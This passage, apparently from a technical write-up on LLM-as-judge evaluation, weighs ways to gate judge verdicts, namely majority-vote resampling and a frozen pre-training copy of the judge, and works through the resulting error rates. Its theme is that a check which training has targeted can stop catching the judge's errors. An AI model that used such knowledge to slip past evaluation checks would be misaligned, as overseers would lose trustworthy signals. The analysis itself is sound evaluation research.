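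A gate could also use a check that the training did not target, such as resampling. The J1 judge rewarded for each correct verdict still varied between runs, and a majority vote over 32 samples raised its accuracy from 59.2% to 61.9%. But resampling predicted judges' errors poorly in Badshah and colleagues' tests, so it is a weak substitute for an order swap.

A developer could also keep a copy of the judge from before training and use it only to decide when the gate closes. If training had settled the 20 contradictions evenly between right and wrong verdicts, the old copy would still flag all 20 pairs, including the 10 new consistent errors, and the error rate among accepted verdicts would return to 12.5%. If labels had settled all 20 correctly, the old copy would withhold 20 correct verdicts and raise the error rate among the rest from 10% to 12.5%. The developer should therefore count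 the consistent errors before deciding to keep the old copy. Using it would take two extra calls per pair, and none of these studies tested it.
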